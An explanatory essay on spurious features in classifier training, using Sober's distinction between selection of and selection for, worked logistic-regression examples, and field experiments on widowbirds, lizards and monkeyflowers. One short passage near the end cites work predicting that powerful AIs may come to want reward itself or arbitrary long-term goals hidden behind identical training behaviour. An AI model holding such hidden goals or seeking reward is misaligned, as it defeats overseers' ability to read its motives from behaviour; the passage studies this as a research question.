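# Decorrelating spurious features in training data, and whether training then selects for the intended feature

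## Correlated features and the difference between selection of and selection for

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that a system learns to rely on when its designer wanted it to rely on something else. In the standard example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a program trained on labelled photographs can get "cow" right by detecting either the animal or the grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-labelling service a picture of a cow in an Alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

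Most of the paper is about a larger test, which provides stronger evidence than a few hand-picked pictures. Camera traps are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those locations and on pictures from nine others in the same region. It got 19% wrong at the familiar locations and 41% wrong at the new ones. When they cropped the pictures to a box around each animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The background is therefore probably only part of the problem, since lighting and camera angle also change with the location, though the cropped pictures still include some background.

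The animal here is the *intended feature*, the property of the input that the designer wants the trained system to respond to. The pasture is a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the correct answer in training but that the designer does not want the system to rely on. Features are *coextensive* when they are present in exactly the same cases of a dataset. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes this limiting case, with every camel on sand and every cow on grass. A model can do well on such pictures and then fail on a *conflict example*, such as a cow on sand, where the intended and spurious features point to different answers.

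Far larger and more varied training data had not removed the problem by 2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations from ordinary tests of visual question answering. In one, an umbrella leads a model to answer "rainy" even though the sun is visible. They then generated new pictures containing each misleading feature. OpenAI's o3 answered 50% of the questions about these pictures correctly, compared with 85% of ordinary questions from the same tests. Guessing would have scored 41% on the new pictures. Yang and colleagues started from GPT-4o's mistakes and kept the cases that at least one of three models did badly on, so the scores don't measure how common such failures are. But o3 did badly even though it was not one of those three models.

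Attributing a model's failure to the background requires care. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual surroundings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. The CLIP family of image-and-text models does much worse when the surroundings are unusual. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain that gap.

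### What training minimizes

A classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. In the simplest case, there are two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and the formula multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The sign of the score is the predicted class. Multiplying the score by y gives the *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the score moves further from zero on the correct side.

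A *loss* function turns the margin into a penalty. The usual one for classification is the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

It is large for a confident mistake and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, without ever getting there. *Training* is the search for weights that make the loss small over the training examples, and *gradient descent* is the standard way to search. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a little way downhill, and repeats:

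new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

*Empirical risk minimization* is training that minimizes only the average loss over the training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call its most common form, gradient descent on the logistic loss, "default-ERM". The quantity being minimized contains no term for the designer's intention. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a network will learn a shortcut feature as long as the feature helps to reduce the error. If the training pictures with grass are exactly those with cows, a grass detector and a cow detector with equally large scores have the same loss on every training picture.

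### Two traits that always occur together

Evolutionary biology had this problem first. An animal's traits come in bundles, and when a kind of animal flourishes, everything in the bundle spreads. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, keeps two notions apart:

- There is *selection of* a trait when individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, whatever the cause.
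- There is *selection for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

To see the difference, suppose that some animals in a population have hearts and others don't. Hearts pump blood, and they also make a thumping noise. Some generations later every animal has a heart, because the animals that pumped blood did better. The animals that thumped did equally well, since they were the same animals. There was selection of both pumping and thumping, but selection for pumping only, because pumping helped the animals and the noise didn't.

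Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, makes the same point with a toy. It contains red, yellow and green balls, of which the red are the largest and the green the smallest. Inside are several discs with holes that get smaller from one disc to the next on the way down. When the toy is turned upside down and shaken, all the balls collect at one end. When it is turned upright and shaken again, the red balls stay on top, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom. If reaching the bottom counts as success, the toy has selected the green balls, which are also the small balls. But they get through the holes because of their size, so there is selection for being small and none for being green. Staying on top could equally count as success, in which case there would be selection for being big but still none for being red.

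The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected the idea that nature can work like the toy. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), they argued that natural selection, as Darwin's theory describes it, cannot distinguish coextensive traits. Fodor's earlier paper *Against Darwinism* gives the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where nearly all the small black dots in the air are flies, snapping at flies and snapping at black dots get the frog the same meals, so the two dispositions affect its fitness equally. The question is which disposition selection favoured.

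Sober reconstructs the book's argument in four premises. Let T and T* be two coextensive traits.

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, then certain counterfactuals must be true, roughly that T would have spread and T* would not if the two had been uncorrelated.
2. If those counterfactuals are true, then either natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about selection for.
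3. Natural selection is mindless.
4. There are no laws about selection for.

It would follow that there is never selection for T without selection for T*. The second premise is the odd one, but an example from Fodor makes it less odd. A grandmother breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best happen to have the most elaborate roots, but she chooses them for their price and may know nothing about roots. Her purpose determines what she would do if the zinnias with the best price no longer had the most elaborate roots, whereas natural selection has no purpose that could determine this.

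Sober accepts the first and third premises. He argues that the second is wrong if laws have to be empirical, and that the fourth is wrong if mathematical truths can count as laws. But his main reply doesn't depend on a view about laws. Selection for, unlike selection of, is a causal notion. If pumping blood keeps animals alive and thumping does nothing, there is selection for pumping, and no mind has to notice the difference, just as there is no mind in the toy. Fodor concedes something close to this in *Against Darwinism*. Discussing a version of the toy with round holes, he says that the structure of the device makes it true that a round pebble of another colour would have passed. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature should not make such counterfactuals true as well.

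In a reply to their critics for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say they never denied that there is a fact about which of two coextensive traits causes fitness, and they call the idea that there is none "preposterous". They object to the theory because, in their view, it lets selection act only on correlations between traits and fitness, which are identical for both traits. They add that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", then saying that a trait was selected for cannot explain its success, any more than being a bachelor explains being unmarried.

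This last objection seems right when "selection for pumping" is meant to explain why pumping helps, since physiology explains that, but harmless otherwise. Biologists mostly want to explain why nearly every animal in the population now has a heart. The effect of pumping on survival in earlier generations is a separate fact from the present frequency of hearts, and can explain that frequency.

The point about correlations is still useful, whatever one thinks of the book. A complete list of which animals survived and which died fits selection for pumping blood and selection for making a thumping noise equally well, and a longer list of the same kind wouldn't help. We can only tell the two apart by knowing how the process works or by running an experiment that stops the pumping but leaves the noise.

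### A classifier with two perfect features

The same situation fits into a classifier small enough to work out by hand, a stripped-down relative of one that Puli and colleagues analyse. Every training example is an object with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. *Shape*, the intended feature, equals y. *Colour*, the spurious feature, equals 2y. Both give the label away completely, but colour is the stronger signal, because its numbers are twice as large. The classifier has one weight for each:

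score = (shape weight × shape) + (colour weight × colour)

The margin on every training example is then the shape weight plus twice the colour weight. The loss depends only on this sum, so very different weights can give the same loss.

| Shape weight | Colour weight | Margin in training | Sum of squared weights | Margin on a conflict example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
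| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The first classifier uses shape alone, the second uses colour alone and the third mixes them. All three give the same score to every example in the training data, so more data of this kind could not be used to rank them. Only the last column distinguishes them, and training never computes those values.

Gradient descent nevertheless leads to a definite ratio between the weights. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the feature that the weight multiplies, so at every step the colour weight moves exactly twice as far as the shape weight. If both start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, one step on the average loss brings the shape weight to 0.05 and the colour weight to 0.1, and a second brings them to about 0.094 and 0.188. The steps get smaller as the loss falls, but the colour weight stays twice as large as the shape weight.

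*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when some choice of weights classifies the data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin weights. These are the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In the example, they are 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for colour, as shown in the last row of the table. Colour then supplies 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of the score on an object of class +1, and shape supplies the other 0.2.

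Suppose a conflict example has a label and shape of +1 but a colour of −2. Its score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier puts it in the wrong class. The classifier gets every conflict example of this kind wrong, even though it classified every training example correctly.

Starting with a classifier that uses shape alone does not help for long. Suppose the weights begin at 1 and 0, so the classifier gets conflict examples right. The loss is still above zero, so gradient descent keeps adding to both weights in the ratio 1 to 2. Once the weights pass 4/3 and 2/3, the classifier gets conflict examples wrong, though its training accuracy has been 100% throughout.

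The training data gave no reason to prefer colour. The model relied more on colour because its signal was stronger, as we can check by recoding colour as y/2, so that its values are smaller than those of shape. The data carry the same information as before, but the maximum-margin weights become 0.8 for shape and 0.4 for colour. Shape now supplies 0.8 of the score, and the model classifies the conflict examples correctly, but only because the scale changed. The method of descent matters as well. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. If both weights moved by equal steps in the original example, as they roughly would under Adam, colour would still supply two thirds of the score.

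Deep networks favour some features over others, even though nobody writes down a feature's strength as a number. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple figures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each determined the class. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues, to see which cue each answer followed. Three different kinds of network nearly always followed colour, and the result held over ten random starting points. When colour was not available as a cue, size took its place. Scimeca and colleagues attribute these preferences to simplicity. A rule with a short description corresponds to far more settings of a network's weights than a complicated rule does, so training is more likely to find it.

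*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for one case of this kind. The correct answer for a two-layer network depends on whether two of its inputs differ, but a third input alone matches the answer in all except a few conflict examples. The share of conflict examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The network learns the third input first, which suppresses its learning of the pair. Its accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the conflict examples, even with about as much data as would teach it the correct rule if the third input were uninformative.

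How often the two features agree makes a large difference. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), a ten-class image classifier learned from pictures with an added shortcut. When the shortcut predicted the class perfectly, the classifier got 10.2% of clean pictures right, about what guessing would give. It got 58.5% right at a correlation of 0.95 and 78.2% at 0.5.

The obvious remedy is *decorrelation*, which is any change to the data, the environments or their weights that stops two features from occurring together. A designer could add red cows, cows on beaches, or objects without the usual pairing of shape and colour, and train again. It is not obvious that Sober's definitions, which were made for populations of organisms, fit the training of a single network. If they do, a new classifier that does well on all these examples might suggest that there was only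 selection of shape before and that there is selection for shape now. The question is whether training selects for the intended feature once the two features are decorrelated.

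## How biologists separate traits that occur together

Biologists have two ways to find out which of several correlated traits selection favours. They can measure the traits and fitness of many individuals and estimate each trait's effect statistically, or they can alter one trait and leave the rest unchanged. The statistical method is easier, but it fails when the traits are perfectly correlated, and it can mislead when the biologist has left out a trait that affects fitness.

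### Separating traits by calculation

Before the 1980s, field biologists usually estimated selection one trait at a time, using the *selection differential*, which is how much selection shifts a trait's average within a generation. If a bird population's beaks average 10 mm before a drought and the survivors' average 10.5 mm, the differential is 0.5 mm. This measures selection of the trait, in Sober's sense, because it includes any benefit from other traits that long-beaked birds tend to have.

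In *The measurement of selection on correlated characters* (1983), Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to take those other traits into account. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reviews forty years of work with their method. Its central equation is

S = Pβ

- S is the list of selection differentials, one for each trait.
- P is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies and how much each pair of traits varies together.
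- β is the list of *selection gradients*. A trait's gradient is the change in relative fitness that goes with a one-unit change in the trait, among individuals that are alike in every other measured trait. Relative fitness is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average.

Suppose that deep beaks crack hard seeds, while the length of the beak makes no difference. We measure both traits in standard deviations, so each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The gradients are 0.5 for depth and 0 for length, which means that a bird one standard deviation above average in depth is 50% fitter than average. The differentials are then

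depth: 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.5

length: 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.4

A biologist who measured only length would conclude that selection strongly favoured long beaks. With both differentials and the correlation, the two equations can be solved for the gradients:

depth: (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5

length: (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0 / 0.36 = 0

In practice, biologists get the same answer from a multiple regression of relative fitness on all the traits at once.

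The calculation works because a correlation of 0.8 leaves some birds with deep, short beaks and others with shallow, long ones. As such birds become rarer, the estimate becomes more sensitive to sampling error. At a correlation of 0.99, the true differentials are 0.5 and 0.495. If sampling error raises the second to 0.505, the estimated gradients are about 0.003 for depth and 0.503 for length, nearly the reverse of the true gradients. At a correlation of 0.8, the same error would only move the gradients to 0.48 and 0.03.

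When the correlation is 1, both equations reduce to the same condition, that the gradients add up to 0.5. The matrix P then has no inverse, and gradients of 0.5 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 0.5, or 3 and −2.5. The classifier with two perfect features had the same problem, since its loss depended only on a weighted sum of its two weights.

Lande and Arnold tried their method on bugs that Arnold had collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. Comparing the dead with the living, they estimated a gradient of −0.74 for wing length and 0.58 for the thorax, although both traits are related to size. Estimating selection on one trait at a time can miss such effects. If these were the only two traits and their correlation were 0.8, for example, the differential for the thorax would be 0.58 − 0.8 × 0.74, or about −0.01. The average thorax would hardly change despite strong selection for a large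 one.

### Why a regression is not enough

A regression adjusts only for the traits that someone has measured. Svensson gives the example of a bird species in which males with longer tails get more mates. Females may like long tails, or healthy males may both grow longer tails and get more mates for some other reason. If health had a gradient of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6 with tail length, a regression that left health out would give the tail a gradient of 0.3 even if the tail had no effect on mating. A larger sample would only make the biologist more confident of the wrong number. Adding a good measure of health would help, if one existed, but some other trait might still be missing. Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw argued in 1987 that an estimated gradient is a provisional hypothesis that needs an experiment to confirm it.

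The regression also assumes that each trait affects fitness directly rather than through another trait. Often one trait does work through another. For example, the shape of a bird's bill affects how fast the bird feeds, which affects whether it survives. If a biologist includes both traits, the gradient for bill shape can be zero, because bill shape makes no further difference among birds that feed equally fast. Yet a better bill does cause birds to survive, so by Sober's definition there is selection for it. A zero gradient can therefore mean either that a trait has no effect on fitness or that its whole effect passes through another trait in the regression.

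### Cutting and gluing tails

The long-tailed widowbird, an African weaverbird, is a real counterpart to the long-tailed bird in Svensson's example. Breeding males are black with tails about half a metre long, while females are drab and short-tailed. In *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, Andersson (1982) tested whether females prefer the tails themselves.

In the Kenyan highlands, Andersson sorted 36 territory-holding males into nine groups of four with similar tails and territories, then randomly assigned the four males in each group to different treatments. Andersson cut one male's tail to about 14 cm and glued the removed feathers onto another male, whose tail became 20 to 30 cm longer. A third male had his tail cut and glued back together, and the fourth kept his tail as it was. According to *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, an interview with Andersson (Sridhar,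 2017), Andersson originally planned to use only the untouched birds as a control, but added the cut-and-repaired birds in case the operation itself had an effect.

Females nest in the territory of the male they mate with, so Andersson could count a male's mates by searching the grass for nests. Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* reports that the males did not differ significantly before the treatment. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. In his abstract, Andersson stresses that males with lengthened tails did better than males with normal or shortened tails.

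Because the choice was random, healthy and sickly males were equally likely to get a long tail. The added length therefore had no correlation, on average, with health, age or anything else about the bird, including traits that nobody thought of. In the equation, its differential then depends only on its own variance and gradient. With nine males to a treatment, chance could still have put more of the attractive males in one treatment. Matching the males first made this less likely, as did subtracting the nests that each male already had.

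Randomly assigning tail lengths cannot separate a long tail from its effects on the male. A long-tailed male might keep his territory for longer, and females might settle there for the grass. Andersson found that males with shortened tails kept their territories for as long as the others did, which suggests that females were choosing males by their tails. But DNA paternity tests did not exist yet, so Andersson used the number of nests as a proxy for the number of offspring.

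Males of a related species, the red-collared widowbird, have two ornaments, a long tail and a red patch on the throat. Pryke, Andersson and Lawes (2001), in *Sexual Selection of Multiple Handicaps in the Red-Collared Widowbird*, found that females chose by tail length and disregarded the red collar or even selected against it. They suggest that the collar works in contests between males. Two ornaments on the same bird can therefore affect his success in different ways, one through female choice and the other through contests with rivals.

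### Larger and smaller lizards

The size of a newly hatched lizard is also correlated with other factors. A hatchling from a large egg may have a healthier mother or different genes. In *Allometric Engineering*, Sinervo, Doughty and colleagues (1992) separated size from these factors by changing the amount of yolk in the eggs of side-blotched lizards. They used a syringe to remove about 18% of the yolk from half the eggs in a clutch, and the hatchlings were about 18% smaller. They pierced the other eggs with the needle but removed no yolk. Both groups had the same mother, so the difference in size between them came from the yolk removal.

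To make larger hatchlings, biologists operated on females early in egg production and removed the yolk from all but two or three of the developing eggs. The remaining eggs received the yolk that would have gone to the whole clutch and grew about 20% larger than normal. As a control, some females had the anaesthetic and surgery but lost no yolk.

Sinervo and colleagues released 1,668 hatchlings at two sites in California over two breeding seasons and recaptured the survivors after about a month, and again at maturity. They analyzed early and late clutches separately for each site and year, which gave eight cases. Survival rose steadily with egg size in only two of them, although the biologist David Lack had assumed that larger offspring survive better, and most theories of egg size had followed him. The sex of the hatchling explained part of the difference. At one of the sites, larger females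 consistently survived better, while males of intermediate size usually did best.

The study also allows a direct check on the regression method. For females, the gradient was 0.196 among hatchlings of natural size and 0.180 when the analysis included the altered ones. The two estimates share some data, so they were likely to be fairly close, but natural variation does not seem to have been badly misleading here. Among males, the experiment mainly made the pattern easier to detect. The advantage of intermediate males was only marginally significant with 240 hatchlings of natural size, but samples as small as 72 were enough to detect it when they included altered hatchlings.

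### Breeding new combinations

Biologists can alter only some traits with glue or syringes, but they can also use breeding to produce combinations of traits that rarely occur in the wild. In the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, wing size is so closely correlated with body size that few individuals have wings much too large or too small for their bodies. Either development links the two traits, or selection removes butterflies with unusual proportions.

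Anthony Frankino and colleagues published a test of both explanations in 2005. For several generations, they bred some lines from butterflies with large forewings for their bodies and other lines from butterflies with small ones. The proportions changed readily, so development was not keeping them fixed. When males from these lines competed for mates with males of ordinary proportions, the ordinary males did better. Selection seems to favour a match between wing and body more than a particular size of either. Separate gradients for the two sizes could miss this, but Lande and Arnold's full regression can detect it because it includes a term for the product of two traits.

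Plants that depend on the same kind of pollinator tend to evolve similar sets of floral traits (Johnson 2025, *Pollination ecotypes and the origin of plant species*). The monkeyflower *Mimulus lewisii* has pink flowers and attracts bumblebees. Its relative *Mimulus cardinalis* has red flowers, with a different shape and more nectar, and attracts hummingbirds. Because the flowers differ in several traits at once, watching the two species would not show which differences the pollinators respond to.

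Bradshaw and Schemske (1999), in *Pollinator preference and the evolution of floral traits in monkeyflowers (Mimulus)*, crossed two monkeyflower species, then crossed the hybrids with one another. This reshuffled the genes, so that flower colour, size and nectar occurred in many combinations. Bees preferred large flowers with little pigment, and hummingbirds preferred flowers with a lot of nectar and red pigment. A gene variant that added yellow pigment reduced bee visits by 80%.

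The same two biologists later isolated the effect of colour more sharply. A stretch of chromosome called *YUP* controls the yellow pigment. They crossed hybrids back to one of the parent species for four generations, each time keeping plants with the other species' version of *YUP*. In the end the plants shared an expected 97% of their genome with that parent species but had flowers of a new colour. The team put the plants out in a field and counted visits per thousand flower-hours:

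| Species | Version of *YUP* | Flower colour | Bumblebee visits | Hummingbird visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M. lewisii* | own | pink | 15.4 | 0.02 |
| *M. lewisii* | swapped | yellow-orange | 2.63 | 1.44 |
| *M. cardinalis* | own | red | 0.15 | 189 |
| *M. cardinalis* | swapped | dark pink | 10.9 | 168 |

Hummingbirds visited the yellow-orange flowers 68 times as often as the pink ones, and bees visited the dark pink flowers 74 times as often as the red ones. These multiples are uncertain because the low rates are based on a single hummingbird visit and two bee visits. The bees' preference for pink over yellow-orange is much better supported, since it is based on 1,090 visits. The table also shows that hummingbirds visited the dark pink flowers nearly as often as the red ones, so colour is a small part of what draws them to *M. cardinalis*.

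The new colour would not necessarily have spread. Yellow-orange plants got only 26% as many visits in total as pink ones, and bumblebees would have had to be nine times scarcer for the two colours to get equal numbers of visits. A trait's gradient therefore depends on the plant's surroundings as well as on the plant. Fitness also depends on the seeds and pollen that result from visits, not just on the number of visits.

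### Experiments by people on a process without a mind

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object to the theory of natural selection, but they accept experiments of this kind in general. To find out which ingredient of whisky on the rocks makes you tipsy, they say, you can drink the whisky without the ice and then drink iced water.

Sober replies that anyone who accepts the experiment with the drink must also accept its counterpart in biology, since selection for a trait is a causal relation too. A biologist could muffle some hearts and stop others from pumping, and see which change harmed the animals. Geneticists do something similar with knockouts, in which they disable a chosen gene. If two genes always occur together, they can disable each one alone, then both. Disabling both matters because either gene may be enough to keep the animal alive. In that case, disabling one does no harm, and only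 the double knockout shows that the genes do anything.

In all these cases, someone separates the traits on purpose. Sober thinks the experiments can still teach us about a process that has no purpose, such as natural selection, because they reveal causal facts that don't depend on the experimenter. Andersson's plans explain why a particular widowbird ended up with a longer tail, but not why females nested in its territory, since the females knew nothing of the plans. If the glued tail affected them in the same way as a grown one would, then long tails were already attracting females before the experiment.

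### What can go wrong

A manipulation may change more than its target. Control operations account for the effects of handling, but not for all the side effects of the change itself. Sinervo and colleagues worried that surgery on the mothers might have damaged the enlarged hatchlings. They pointed out that the largest females survived well in the same seasons when the largest males survived badly, so any damage would have had to affect only one sex.

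Genetic methods have side effects too. When *YUP* moved into the other species, neighbouring stretches of chromosome moved with it. The altered monkeyflowers resembled their parent species in shape and size somewhat less than their unaltered siblings did, although both had similar amounts of nectar. Natural colour changes can isolate colour even less well. *M. cardinalis* and another red species each have a yellow form in the wild, and *Within-species floral evolution reveals convergence in adaptive walks during incipient pollinator shift* (2025) reports that bumblebees with no experience of flowers preferred the yellow forms. But those forms also had more scent and wider openings, so the preference may not be for colour alone.

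Breeding cannot separate two traits when a single gene causes both. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, imagine mice in which one gene makes an animal both small and green-eyed, where being small helps it escape predators and eye colour has no effect. A biologist could instead stunt some of the large, blue-eyed mice with a poor diet, but diet affects many traits at once. Preziosi, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *The Fitness of Manipulating Phenotypes*, raised ladybird beetles on six diets and found that the correlations among their traits differed between diets. They warn that selection estimates from such animals may not match selection in the wild.

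Another problem is that experiments often push traits outside their natural range. Babonis, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits*, count this as a strength of the best studies, and it makes effects easier to detect. But Andersson's lengthened tails were longer than any that males grow naturally, so a preference for them does not prove that females care about the smaller differences among ordinary males. Andersson told Sridhar that nobody had tested this in the species, although mating success correlates with the size of natural ornaments in many other birds. The limit was different in the lizards, because late in the season the egg size that would have produced the most surviving offspring was often larger than females could safely lay.

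Finally, a present-day experiment measures only current selection, and a trait may have spread for one reason and persist for another. Sober grants that why hearts evolved is a question about the past, but this doesn't help Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, because their argument also covered present selection. The monkeyflower experiment imitates the first step of a shift from bees to hummingbirds only if the common ancestor resembled the pink, bee-pollinated species. *Ancient and recent introgression shape the evolutionary history of pollinator adaptation* (2021) revised the family tree of these plants and reopened the question of whether it did. A shift from bees to hummingbirds is still more likely, since it seems to be far more common among flowering plants than the reverse, but the ancestor could have relied on hummingbirds.

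### Measuring selection and changing it

Andersson altered the length of 18 birds' tails for one season, and their chicks could not inherit the change. The experiment broke a correlation in a few birds to learn what selection was doing in a population that otherwise stayed as it was. Experimenters can also break a correlation throughout a population and let selection continue from there.

In the beak example, suppose new combinations of genes reduce the correlation between depth and length from 0.8 to 0. The gradients are still 0.5 for depth and 0 for length, so there is still no selection for length. But the differential for length falls from 0.4 to 0, so there is no longer selection of length either, and long beaks stop becoming more common along with deep ones.

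Changing the surroundings can alter the selection gradients themselves. Fodor's frogs, for example, did equally well by snapping at flies or at any black dot. A biologist could throw a few pellets past some frogs to see which of them snap. This would show what those frogs do, and the population would go on evolving as before. But if pellets filled the air for a hundred generations, frogs that swallowed them would go hungry, and selection would favour frogs that could tell flies from pellets. That ability might spread, but its spread would not show that selection had favoured it before the pellets came. In machine learning, pictures of cows on beaches can likewise be used to test a trained model or be added to its training data.

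## What it means for training to select for a feature

Sober's definitions are about organisms that survive and reproduce. Most training runs involve a single network, which does neither, so it is not obvious that training selects anything.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

The usual reason to doubt that training is a form of selection is that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, some of which survive while others die. The LessWrong post *optimisation selective versus predictive* counts gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, and a reader objected that all the other examples involve variation and selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, but points out that mutations are also random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of lower loss.

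Selection may not need rivals, however. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, describes a lock with 23 letter wheels that must spell a certain phrase. If someone spins all the wheels once a second, the phrase should take about 10²⁵ years to appear. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the phrase takes about ten minutes. There is only one lock and nothing copies it, yet the process builds on its earlier successes. Arthur calls this *cumulative selection* and gives three conditions for it: the system varies, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it.

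Arthur argues that gradient descent meets these conditions. The weights vary partly at random, because each step usually uses a random sample of the training data. They change quickly where the loss is steep and slowly near a minimum, and a small learning rate keeps successive states similar. Arthur admits that the gradient biases the variation, but compares this to the breeding of domestic animals. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder chooses among existing animals, whereas gradient descent never tries the worse alternatives.

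*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that random variation and selection in a single network can, on average, match gradient descent. The network's weights undergo small random mutations, and each mutation is then kept or discarded with a probability that depends on how it changes the loss. Averaged over many runs, the weights follow the same path as under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β sets how strongly the change in loss affects whether a mutation is kept. Gradient descent produces this average result without trying any mutations.

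There is also a more general connection. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) discusses a law, due to the biologist Steven Frank, that describes how natural selection and gradient descent both change a system:

change = M × f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of fitness or loss, M sets how readily the system moves in each direction, b is a bias and ξ is noise. For gradient descent, M is the learning rate. For an evolving population, it describes the heritable variation in the traits. But Bayesian updating fits the same law, so a process that fits it is not necessarily selection.

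Justin Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, agrees that selection can act on things that do not reproduce, but sets a stricter test: the survival of one must affect the survival of others. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, and about two weeks later only one does. This is selection because the connection that stays drives out the others. When hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, there is no selection, because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. Under Hebb's rule, two neurons that often fire together become more likely to do so again. Garson counts this as selection only if some connections gain at the expense of others.

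Gradient descent is a borderline case by this test. In the classifier with two perfect features, the weights affect each other. The shape weight's second step was about 0.044, smaller than the roughly 0.049 it would have been without colour, because colour had already removed some of the loss. Yet both weights keep growing, and neither eliminates the other. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) looks for competing features inside a network, and describes a gradient step as reinforcing the paths to useful ones. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) identifies the initial variation with the random starting weights. These descriptions make gradient descent look more like Garson's cases, although a feature that gets no reinforcement need not disappear.

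Sober's causal question makes sense for gradient descent, whether or not we call it selection. He compares having a trait with having the alternatives present in the population. In training, the alternatives are networks with slightly different weights, and the slope of the loss measures how much better or worse they would do. We can therefore ask whether a disposition lowered the loss, and whether training strengthened it for that reason. Philosophers already ask similar questions about learning. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, appeals to histories of learning as well as histories of selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers language models in light of Nicholas Shea's view that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can determine what counts as success.

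### Dispositions, features and representations

Training can select for a disposition of the network, such as responding to shape. It does not select for shape itself, because shape is a property of the objects in the pictures, and training changes only the network. Similarly, evolution can select for snapping at flies without selecting any flies. The *target of training* is the disposition that training selected for, as opposed to whatever came along with it.

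One might instead mean that training selected for an internal representation of shape, such as a group of neurons that become active when an object has a certain outline. But unless the loss includes a penalty on the weights, it depends only on the network's outputs, so it can favour one representation over another only if they lead to different outputs.

Networks with matching outputs can differ internally. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of image classifiers from identical starting weights. The two networks in each pair learned the same tasks in opposite orders, then had the same further training. In a version with rotated handwritten digits, all five pairs ended up matching in behaviour, but the further training had not removed traces of the different orders from their internal representations.

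The motives of AI systems raise the same problem. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses several predictions about what powerful AIs will want, including reward itself and almost arbitrary long-term goals. The justification for each is that an AI with that motive would behave in a way that reinforcement learning favours. If the different motives produce the same behaviour throughout training, we cannot infer from its success which motive the AI has.

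### Where the sorting toy misleads

In the sorting toy, colour does nothing to get a ball through a hole. It is tempting to think of colour in the classifier the same way, as something that merely accompanies shape. We can check this as geneticists do with knockouts, by disabling one weight at a time. The classifier with a shape weight of 0.2 and a colour weight of 0.4 has the following losses in training:

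| Weight set to zero | Margin in training | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0.31 |
| shape | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| colour | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| both | 0 | 0.69 |

Disabling either response raises the loss, and disabling the response to colour raises it more. Responding to colour therefore lowers the loss, whereas being green does not help a ball get selected. Colour also differs from beak length, which had a selection gradient of zero in the earlier example.

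By Sober's definition, then, training selects for both responding to shape and responding to colour, because both dispositions cause the loss to fall. This classifier fits Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's conclusion that there is never selection for only one of two coextensive traits, though not because selection lacks a mind or laws.

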